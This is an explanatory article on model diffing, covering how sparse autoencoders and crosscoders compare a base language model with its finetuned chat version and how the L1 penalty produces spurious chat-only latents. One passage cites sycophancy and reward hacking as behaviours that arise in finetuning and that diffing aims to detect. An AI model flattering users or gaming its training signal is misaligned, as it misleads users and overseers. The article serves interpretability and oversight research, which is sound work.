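# Using sparse autoencoders to find what finetuning adds to a language model

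## Comparing a model before and after finetuning: the background

Model diffing compares a neural network, usually a large language model, before and after finetuning to find how its internal representations and computations changed. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. The main tool for model diffing is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal states into pieces that a person can try to name.

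Developers train a language model in at least two stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if the text were an exam. In finetuning, developers continue training the same network on a much smaller body of material, such as example conversations, ratings of answers, or problems with checkable solutions. The result is often a chat model, which follows instructions, takes turns with a user and declines some requests. The base and chat models normally share an architecture, so researchers can compare their internal states on the same text, layer by layer.

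### Why study only the change

One reason to study only the changes made by finetuning is that they could be easier to reverse-engineer than a whole network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, reasoning that finetuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining, so its changes should be limited in scope. For example, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning (training by reward) behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

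That share may grow. According to the scaling laws fitted in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), extra pretraining is the better use of a small amount of compute, but reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total grows. Four percent of the compute may also produce more or less than four percent of the change in the model, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that change.

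Studies of what finetuning does to a network give a better reason for optimism. Minder and colleagues collect many studies in which finetuning reweights components that the base model already has, or strengthens existing circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task). The changes tend to be in the upper layers, and the finetuned parameters stay close to the original ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, adds results in which finetuning masks an ability in a way that is easy to reverse, and others in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely carry over to its finetuned version. These results lead Lindsey and colleagues to hope that finetuning makes a small set of changes and leaves the model mostly unchanged.

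Finetuning may mainly modulate what is already in the model, but Minder and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive evidence for this "remains elusive", since much of the earlier work followed one particular circuit or used toy models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes finetuning the same way, but it relies on several of the same studies, so it adds little independent support.

Safety is another reason to compare the two models, and it would hold even if finetuning turned out to change the model a lot. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that many worrying behaviours arise during finetuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task). The main argument for diffing in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool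 for AI* (2026) is that human-written benchmarks cover only risks people have already imagined, whereas comparing two models might reveal a difference nobody was looking for.

### Where the idea came from

The name "model diffing" comes from software, where a tool called a diff lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program so that a programmer doesn't have to reread all of it. In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the problem of doing this for neural networks was first articulated in 2018 by OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group. Chris Olah, who led the team, pitched model diffing as a safety strategy in a talk at a 2019 workshop in Iceland. Olah is also an author of the note, so this history is partly his own account of his team's work. Lindsey and colleagues also credit Shah and colleagues with posing a similar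 problem later, and Roger Grosse with developing the idea independently in unpublished work.

An early public description of model diffing appeared in November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a summary of Olah's thinking that Olah called "pretty accurate" in a comment. The summary describes model diffing as a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts and abstractions. An overseer could use it to follow how a model evolves over the whole course of training, which is a broader use than comparing the model before and after finetuning.

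Researchers had compared networks long before this, mostly by measuring how similar two whole representations are. Lindsey and colleagues trace this work back to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell, who described each network by the distances it puts between data points and then compared those distances. In 2017, a method called SVCCA used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique for finding matching directions in two sets of measurements. These methods often return an aggregate score. An auditor can learn from a score of 0.9 that two models are alike, but not which concept accounts for the remaining difference, which is what diffing is meant to find.

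The term has since widened. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) use it for any method that automatically finds systematic differences in behaviour between two models, including methods in which a language model describes the differences. In their tests, an improved method using a language model performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders and typically found more abstract differences. Anyone who only wants to know how two models behave differently can therefore consider this simpler option first. The older sense of the term concerns what happens inside the models, and studying that requires a way to write an internal state as a list of parts.

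### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

As a language model processes text, it holds at every layer and every token position a vector of $d$ numbers, called an activation. In the kind of network that underlies current language models, the transformer, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum that passes through all of them. Each layer reads the stream and adds two contributions to it. The attention module mainly brings in information from other token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at one position. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

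$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input tokens. This sum is the usual place to look when comparing a base model with a chat model.

Reading an activation one coordinate at a time mostly fails, because single units in a network often respond to several concepts that have nothing visible in common. The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model represents many more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions only nearly perpendicular. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Units with mixed meanings can arise even when features do not outnumber units, and the methods below can find interpretable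 directions where there is no superposition, so their success does not confirm the hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. Researchers run the model on a large corpus, collect its activations at one place, and train a small network to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called latents. There are more latents than dimensions, commonly by a factor of four to eight for the middle layers. The encoder decides how strongly each latent fires:

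$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b_{\text{in}}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder turns those strengths back into an activation:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$, the direction that the latent contributes whenever it fires. What the dictionary fails to reproduce, $h - \hat{h}$, is the reconstruction error. Training minimises, on average over the corpus,

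$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

in which the first term is the reconstruction loss and the second rewards sparsity, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. To find out what a latent stands for, people (or, increasingly, other language models) read the passages on which it fires most strongly and propose a concept. "Latent" is thus the name for the dictionary entry, and "feature" for the concept that somebody takes it to represent.

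Many problems in model diffing start with the sparsity term. The goal is to have few active latents, a count called L0, but the loss above penalizes L1, the total size of the activations. Suppose a dictionary of three latents can encode the same activation as either $(3, 0, 1)$ or $(1, 1, 1)$. The first encoding has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 4, while the second has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 3. The first is sparser by count, but the second has the lower L1 penalty. People use L1 anyway because gradient descent needs a slope, and L0 is flat almost everywhere. For example, reducing an active latent from 3 to 2.9 doesn't change L0.

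L1 has two well-known side effects. First, halving every latent's activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. SAE training usually prevents this by holding each decoder vector at length one. Second, L1 shrinks activations. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature at strength $s$, and one latent with a unit-length decoder vector points exactly along it. If the latent's activation is $z$, the loss is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 is reconstructed at 2.5. A feature of strength 0.4 is left out entirely, because any positive activation would add more to the penalty than it removed from the reconstruction error. Later SAE designs avoid shrinkage by limiting the number of active latents directly, for example by keeping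 only the $k$ largest activations without penalizing their size.

### Measuring and changing behaviour

A dictionary describes activations. To connect it with the model's behaviour, researchers change an activation during a run and observe the output. Steering adds a direction, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ may be a latent's decoder vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes a direction, for instance by subtracting the latent's contribution $z_j d_j$. Both results are hard to interpret on their own, because an ablation with no effect may only mean that the model carries the same information elsewhere, and steering can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

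The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of such an effect. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when they are identical and grows large when $Q$ gives almost no probability to tokens that $P$ favours.

### What a label such as "chat-only" leaves open

A single dictionary can cover both models, as in a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on the two at once. Researchers call a latent in such a dictionary chat-only if it contributes to the chat model's activations and not at all to the base model's. The label describes the dictionary, and Barez and colleagues advise treating any supposedly model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis. The label leaves four questions open.

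1. Is the concept absent from the base model's activations? An SAE trades accuracy for sparsity, and the shrinkage example shows a feature vanishing from the dictionary while it remains in the activation. With two models, the same thing could happen on one side only.

2. Does it affect behaviour? Barez and colleagues imagine a latent for "confessing previous faults" that turns up in a finetuned model alone. Finding it would not establish that the finetuned model uses it when it answers. Nor would it show that the original model lacks representations that could steer it into confessing.

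3. Does it have a stable meaning? Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and rare, context-bound features vary the most. A latent can also have gaps. In one example in the survey, a latent for words that start with S stays silent on "short", because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. A name drawn from the top few passages will not reveal this.

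4. Is it new, or an old concept used on new inputs? A base model may well represent the idea of a harmful request, having read about plenty of them, and finetuning may only have taught the model to bring that idea up when a user's message arrives. Minder and colleagues call their inability to tell these cases apart a significant limitation, since the crosscoder has no mechanism for it. The distinction could matter most for reasoning models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) has its thesis in its title, and it proposes that the difference made by reasoning training lies at a higher level than individual directions in activation space. If so, a search for new latents would be looking in the wrong place.

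## How a crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in two activations and reconstructs both. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to follow concepts through several layers of one model, then applied the same design to layers from different models. A crosscoder matches latents between the models during training. The alternative is to train a separate SAE on each model and match the latents afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues consider this approach for layers and expect it to be difficult, particularly because of the randomness in SAE training.

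### From one token to two reconstructions

Suppose a text ends with a user's question, and consider its last token. Researchers run the text through the base model and the chat model and record the residual stream at the same layer in each. This gives two vectors of the same length, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder has one matrix for each model and adds the two results before determining which latents fire:

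$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{in}}^{\text{base}} h^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{in}}^{\text{chat}} h^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{in}}\right).$$

The output is a single list of latent activations, $z$. Two decoders then turn this one list into two reconstructions:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{out}}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{out}}^{\text{chat}}.$$

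Each latent therefore has one activation and two decoder vectors. Apart from some details of the loss, training a crosscoder is the same as joining the two models' activations into one vector of twice the length and training an ordinary SAE on it.

Here is an example with two dimensions and two latents. The base activation is $(2, 0)$ and the chat activation is $(2, 3)$. Latent 1, which stands for "this is a question", is shared because its decoder vector is $(1, 0)$ in both models. Latent 2, which stands for "the assistant answers next", is chat-only because its decoder vector is $(0, 1)$ in the chat model and $(0, 0)$ in the base model. If the encoder outputs $z = (2, 3)$ and the biases are zero, the crosscoder reconstructs both activations exactly, with $2(1,0) + 3(0,0) = (2, 0)$ for the base model and $2(1,0) + 3(0,1) = (2, 3)$ for the chat model.

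Latent 2 has an activation of 3 on this token whichever model we are reconstructing, because both reconstructions use the same $z$. It adds nothing to the base model's reconstruction because its base decoder vector is zero. The term "chat-only" describes only its decoder vectors. The encoder can still use the base activation to determine when latent 2 fires, since the design doesn't set the corresponding encoder weights to zero.

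Because the two models share a single $z$, a crosscoder treats a concept as the same in both if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs between them. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model and treated a concept as the same if it kept the same direction.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

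Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, on average over the text:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right).$$

An ordinary SAE often fixes its decoder vectors at length one, but a crosscoder can't, because comparing the two models depends on letting the lengths differ. Instead, the crosscoder's penalty multiplies each activation by the decoder lengths, so rescaling can't lower it. If $z_j$ halves and both decoder vectors double, the penalty stays the same.

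Summing the lengths of the two decoder vectors treats small vectors very differently from stacking them into one long vector and using its length, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The sum of the lengths is 1.1, and the stacked length is about 1.005. Deleting the base vector reduces the sum by 0.1 but the stacked length by only about 0.005, a twentieth as much.

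As the base vector gets shorter, this gap widens. With the sum, removing a little more length always lowers the penalty by the same amount, while with the stacked length the reduction approaches zero. Suppose a latent fires at some fixed strength and its concept has strength $s$ in the base activation. Write $r$ for the latent's contribution to the base reconstruction. With the sum, the part of the loss that depends on the base vector is $(s - r)^2 + \lambda r$. This has the same form as the loss in the shrinkage example for a single SAE, so the base vector goes to exactly zero whenever $s$ is at most $\lambda/2$. With the stacked length, the penalty is flat at zero, so a nonzero base vector always lowers the loss unless $s$ is zero. A base length of zero in an L1 crosscoder can therefore mean either that the concept is absent from the base model or that it is only weak there, and the second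 case is one source of false chat-only latents.

The versions also penalize shared latents differently. Consider a concept with decoder length 1 and the same activation in each model. Under the sum, the penalty is 2 per unit of activation, whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent or a separate latent for each model. Under the stacked length, the separate pair still has a penalty of 2, but the shared latent's is only 1.41, about 29% less. The stacked version therefore gives the crosscoder an incentive to merge latents across models, while the sum does not.

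Experimental results match this arithmetic. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents, which have a substantial decoder vector in only one model, appear when the loss adds the lengths but not when it uses one joint length. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum even though they found that the stacked version achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. They recommend the stacked version when model-specific features don't matter and the loss doesn't need to be compared with that of ordinary SAEs. The separate cluster of exclusive latents therefore exists partly because of how researchers wrote the loss.

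### Turning two lengths into a score

The relative norm difference compares a latent's two decoder lengths. In the form that Minder and colleagues give, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2 - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2\right)}\right).$$

A latent with chat length 1 and base length 0.1 scores $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.9) = 0.95$. When the chat vector is longer, the formula simplifies to one minus half the ratio of base length to chat length.

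Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and base-only at 0.1 or below. A chat-only latent's base vector is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, but it doesn't have to be zero. In a shared latent, the shorter vector is at least 0.8 times as long as the longer one. They leave latents between these bands unlabeled.

Other papers use a different score, the chat model's share of the total length, $\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| / (\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)$. The two scores agree at the ends and in the middle but not elsewhere:

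| Base length when chat length is 1 | Relative norm difference | Chat share of total length | Label under Minder and colleagues' bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | chat-only |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | chat-only |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | chat-only (at the limit) |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 | shared (at the limit) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |

A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore stricter when applied to the share, because the base vector can then be at most a ninth as long as the chat vector. Like Shi and colleagues, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a share, which it computes for each model in the comparison. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses the base model's share, so a score near 1 there marks a base-specific latent. Comparing counts between papers requires checking both the formula and which model is in the numerator.

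### The 2024 result on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues first used a crosscoder for model diffing on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's chat models, and its base model. They trained a dictionary of 1 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer and plotted the latents' relative decoder lengths. The latents formed three obvious clusters: base-specific, shared and chat-specific. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, which together made up just under 1% of the dictionary.

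This looked like the small diff that people had hoped for, and some of its contents made sense. Lindsey and colleagues found several base-specific latents for the kinds of human-assistant conversations that Anthropic trains Claude not to have. One fires on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. It is plausible that a base model learns about such dialogues from the internet and that finetuning replaces them with a different idea of what an assistant is.

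However, Lindsey and colleagues warn that they cherry-picked these examples. The latents formed clear clusters, but the team couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive ones. They had more luck when they started from a token of interest and looked up which latents fired on it. They describe their findings as mixed and the whole note as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might present at a lab meeting.

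For almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the latent represents the same concept in both models. But for a few thousand, the correlation between the two vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the chat model uses an existing concept in a new way, though they did not investigate it in depth. These latents are about as numerous as the exclusive latents for either model. The relative norm difference can't identify them because it only compares the vectors' lengths, so a search restricted to chat-only latents would miss them all.

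Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later looked at both groups in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, comparing a base model with a version finetuned only to be helpful. Shared latents with poorly aligned directions often fired in specific contexts, and many fired on a single token. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many fired in contexts with no visible connection to each other.

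To find out why, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained crosscoders on artificial activations for two toy models. They generated the activations from a chosen set of features, so they knew which features were shared and which were exclusive. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones.

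Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think exclusive latents are hard to read because latents compete for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models instead of one. If a latent's benefit exceeds its penalty, sharing it therefore doubles the net benefit. When places are scarce, training favours shared latents, and an exclusive latent keeps its place only if it reduces the error on a wide range of inputs, usually by combining several concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that places are scarce for real models, since even their largest dictionary falls far short of covering everything a language model represents. On this account, the hard-to-read latents in the Sonnet experiment may each combine several real differences between the models.

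### An open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders could not examine these latents. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its instruction-tuned version. They released the crosscoder and their training code. The crosscoder has 16,384 latents and reads the residual stream just before layer 14, around the middle of the network.

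They trained it on 400 million tokens. Half came from a version of the Pile, a large collection of general text, without copyrighted material, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They left out the activations at the special token that begins every sequence because these tend to be unusually large and might have destabilised training or wasted latents.

The conversations had to be in a format that worked for both models, a problem that doesn't come up with an SAE on a single model. Gemma's official chat template marks the turns with special tokens, which Kissane and colleagues found often break the base model. Using the template only for the chat model would have given the two models different tokens, so they labelled the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" for both. They were not sure this was right, because they suspected that some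 chat-specific features fire mostly on the special tokens. Minder and colleagues, whose data did include the template, later found that many of their chat-only latents fire mostly on those tokens, so the plain format probably hid part of the difference between the models.

On average, 81 of the crosscoder's latents fired on each token. Its reconstructions explained 77.9% of the variance in the base model's activations and 77.6% in the chat model's. Kissane and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into the models and measured how well each model still predicted the next token. The crosscoder recovered 95.4% of the base model's performance and 95.7% of the chat model's, on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%.

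Those last percentages make the crosscoder look better than it is, because the baseline is a model with its residual stream set to zero, which barely functions. The raw increase in prediction loss was 0.488 for the base model and 0.453 for the chat model. If these are in natural-log units, as is usual, each model on average gave the correct next token a little over 60% of the probability it gave before. Kissane and colleagues had no other public crosscoder to compare with, so they relied on their experience with SAEs. They judged theirs good enough for interpretability research, with substantial room for improvement.

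The three clusters appeared again, with about 225 chat-specific latents and about 60 base-specific ones. Most shared latents again had closely aligned directions, with some clear exceptions. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and, like Lindsey and colleagues, picked the interesting ones:

- Latent 12698 is base-specific and seems to fire when the assistant starts to respond to an instruction.
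- Latent 2325 is chat-specific and seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant starts to respond.
- Latent 15 is shared and seems to fire at the end of an acronym in parentheses. In both models it makes a closing parenthesis more likely.

They found the shared latents easier to interpret but less interesting, and the base-specific ones often hard to understand at a glance.

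The first two latents are surprisingly alike. Both concern the moment when an instruction ends and a response begins, though one belongs only to the base model and the other only to the chat model. Kissane and colleagues speculate that finetuning has to replace old representations of conversations between users and assistants with new ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same resemblance in their models, where the interpretable exclusive latents on both sides fired in similar contexts, many of them related to chatbot behaviour.

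Exclusive latents may also arise because the two models share a single $z$. For example, a base model might have a concept of an assistant refusing a request, which is active while the model reads the refusal. After finetuning, the concept might also depend on what the user asked, so it would be active on somewhat different tokens. One latent with one activation could not fit both versions. The crosscoder could reduce its error by learning a separate latent for each model, even though the underlying concept is nearly the same. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested a crude form of this idea on artificial data in which each feature had some probability of being active in both models together. The crosscoder learned exclusive latents for features that were rarely active together, in similar numbers for the two models.

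That result matters because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, like Lindsey and colleagues, consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models they compared. There is no obvious reason why finetuning should remove as many concepts as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' original toy model did not produce this balance, and neither did the Gemma replication, with its ratio of nearly four to one. They conclude that the balance probably comes from their own models or training setup and is not inherent to crosscoders. Kissane and colleagues could not explain their imbalance either. A commenter on their post suggested that finetuning might make a concept permanently active. A crosscoder could then put the concept in the chat decoder's bias, which carries no penalty, leaving the base model's version as a base-specific latent.

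### Choices before training

Researchers must first decide which layer the crosscoder will read. These projects all chose the middle of the network, and Minder and colleagues did so because they expected the richest representations there. The stream entering layer 14 is the same as the stream leaving layer 13, so Kissane and colleagues' "14" and Minder and colleagues' "13" may refer to the same place. A crosscoder can't detect changes that happen after the point where it reads, and earlier studies found that finetuning mostly changes the upper layers, so the middle is a compromise. Minder and colleagues list their restriction to middle layers of small models as a limitation. When two models have different architectures, researchers may not know which layers correspond, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest having one crosscoder cover several layers of each model.

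A crosscoder can only learn differences that appear in its training text. If finetuning taught a model to decline medical questions and the training text contains none, no latent for that behaviour can form. Researchers therefore usually mix general text with conversations. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a project from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, uses the same Gemma models and chat data as Kissane and colleagues but takes its general text from FineWeb, a filtered web collection. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues measured how much the mixture matters by training on pretraining text alone. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, so most of them did not depend on having conversations in the data.

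The choice of width depends mainly on how much computation is available. A crosscoder for two models has two encoder matrices and two decoders, so training it takes about as much computation as training two SAEs of the same width. The toy experiments suggest that the exclusive latents in a dictionary that is too narrow will represent mixtures of concepts, which is a reason to use a wider dictionary when the goal is to study those latents.

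Kissane and colleagues set the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ to 2 by intuition and did not tune it systematically. In an ordinary SAE, a larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. In an L1 crosscoder, it also raises the strength below which a base decoder vector goes to zero, so it can change how many latents count as chat-only. Other crosscoders, including the one in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, avoid the L1 penalty by using BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch. Kissane and colleagues set the initial length of the decoder vectors to 0.08, after one of them had found that training a crosscoder across layers was quite sensitive to this setting.

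Choices like these can greatly change the number of chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the same pair of Gemma models and found 3,176, compared with about 225 in the replication. The two crosscoders differ in average sparsity and in how they format conversations, among other things. A count reported without these details is very weak evidence of how much finetuning changed the model.

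Finally, researchers must decide whether to rescale the activations. If one model's activations are larger, its reconstruction error will usually contribute more to the loss, and the dictionary will fit that model better at the other's expense. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder across layers, they normalised each layer separately so that all would contribute comparably. Scale also affects the relative norm difference. If the chat model represented everything exactly as the base model does, but 1.25 times as strongly, every latent's chat vector would be 1.25 times as long as its base vector, and every latent would score 0.6, at the edge of the shared band. Minder and colleagues observed a smaller shift in Gemma, where the chat model's larger activations raised the whole distribution of scores. Normalising each model would move the distribution back towards 0.5, but it would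 also erase a real effect of finetuning, since the chat model represents shared concepts more strongly.

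## How the L1 penalty makes shared features look chat-only

The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has 3,176 chat-only latents. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, report that most of them were uninterpretable and looked more like noise than concepts. Competition for places in the dictionary could explain this, but the team also found that the L1 penalty in the training loss can give a concept a base decoder vector of length zero even though both models have the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, an earlier version of their paper on sparsity artifacts, describe two ways this happens, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

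### Complete shrinkage

Take a single concept that both models represent with the same direction, at strength $a$ in the base model and $c$ in the chat model. Suppose that one latent covers it and no other latent helps. Write $r_{\text{base}}$ for the latent's contribution to the base reconstruction, which is its activation times the length of its base decoder vector, and $r_{\text{chat}}$ for its contribution to the chat reconstruction. With squared errors, as in the loss that Lindsey and colleagues use, the crosscoder minimises

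$$(a - r_{\text{base}})^2 + (c - r_{\text{chat}})^2 + \lambda\,(r_{\text{base}} + r_{\text{chat}}).$$

No term contains both contributions, so each has the same solution as the activation in the single-SAE shrinkage example:

$$r_{\text{base}} = \max(0,\ a - \lambda/2), \qquad r_{\text{chat}} = \max(0,\ c - \lambda/2).$$

Suppose the L1 penalty has weight $\lambda = 0.8$ and a concept has strength $a = 0.3$ in the base model and $c = 1$ in the chat model. The loss is lowest when the latent contributes 0 to the base reconstruction and 0.6 to the chat reconstruction, for a total of $0.09 + 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.73$. Reconstructing the base concept in full would remove the 0.09 error but add 0.24 to the penalty. The latent therefore has a relative norm difference of 1 and is labeled chat-only, even though the base model also has the concept. If the decoder norms had matched the true strengths, the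 score would have been 0.85, which is too low for that label.

Concepts above the cut-off also get distorted scores, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from both sides and so takes a larger share of the weaker one:

| Strength in the base model (1 in the chat model) | Score if lengths matched the strengths | Score after the penalty, $\lambda = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
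| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

In this example, any concept with a base strength of up to 0.52 ends up chat-only. Without the penalty, the limit would be 0.2.

A penalty weight of 0.8 is large for a concept of strength 1, which makes the effect easy to see. If the concept had strength 10 in the chat model, the cut-off of 0.4 would be only 4% of that. Dumas and colleagues write that shrinkage can happen when a concept is slightly more important in the chat model. By this arithmetic, a slight difference can make a concept look chat-only only when both strengths are close to the cut-off, and then the chat contribution is tiny too. A chat-only latent can have a large chat contribution only if its concept is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model.

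Researchers already knew that shrinkage affects ordinary SAEs. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and judged the problem significant in practice. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, list shrinkage among several undesirable biases of the L1 penalty. In a crosscoder, the same bias can make a shared feature vanish on the base model's side only, so that finetuning appears to have added it.

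A real latent fires on many tokens at different strengths but has only one base decoder vector for all of them, so the one-latent calculation applies to an average. The base vector goes to zero when the concept's mean strength in the base model, weighted by how strongly the latent fires, is at most $\lambda/2$. Suppose a latent fires equally on ten tokens, and the base model has the concept at strength 1 on three of them and 0 on the other seven. The mean is 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.4, so the base vector is zero even though the concept is at full strength on three tokens.

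The cut-off also depends on how the loss measures error. Minder and colleagues write their loss with unsquared errors, each multiplied by one half, so the cut-off on a single token is a share of the total reconstruction error instead of a fixed strength. With their final penalty weight of 0.041, the base vector would go to zero if the concept made up less than about 8% of the length of the base model's error. The same mechanism therefore applies to their crosscoder, but the numbers in the table don't.

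### Latent decoupling

The second failure can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models, because the summed penalty is the same for one shared latent as for a separate latent in each model. If the activation is 2 and each nonzero decoder vector has length 1, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $2(1 + 1) = 4$ for the shared latent and $2(1 + 0) + 2(0 + 1) = 4$ for the pair. The reconstructions are also the same, so the total loss doesn't change.

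There are also solutions in between. The chat latent could take half of the base vector and leave the other half to its twin, for a penalty of $2(0.5 + 1) + 2(0.5) = 4$. As the chat latent's share of the base vector goes from none to all, its relative norm difference falls from 1 to 0.5 but the loss stays the same, so the loss does not determine the score for such a concept. Gradient descent has no slope to follow from the split solution to the shared one, so the result depends on where training started and on the rest of the dictionary.

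One shared latent does have the advantage of using one place in the dictionary instead of two. This advantage disappears once the concept fires on somewhat different inputs in the two models, which is the fuller case that Minder and colleagues describe. Suppose the concept has strength 2 wherever it occurs, and it occurs in both models on six tokens, in the chat model alone on three, and in the base model alone on one. A single shared latent would fit badly, because it would add the concept to the wrong model's reconstruction on four tokens. Two other dictionaries reconstruct everything exactly:

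| Where the concept occurs | Tokens | Latents firing in a three-latent dictionary | Latents firing in a two-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 6 | shared | chat-only and base-only |
| Chat model alone | 3 | chat-only | chat-only |
| Base model alone | 1 | base-only | base-only |
| Total L1 penalty, without $\lambda$ | | 32 | 32 |
| Total latent firings | | 10 | 16 |

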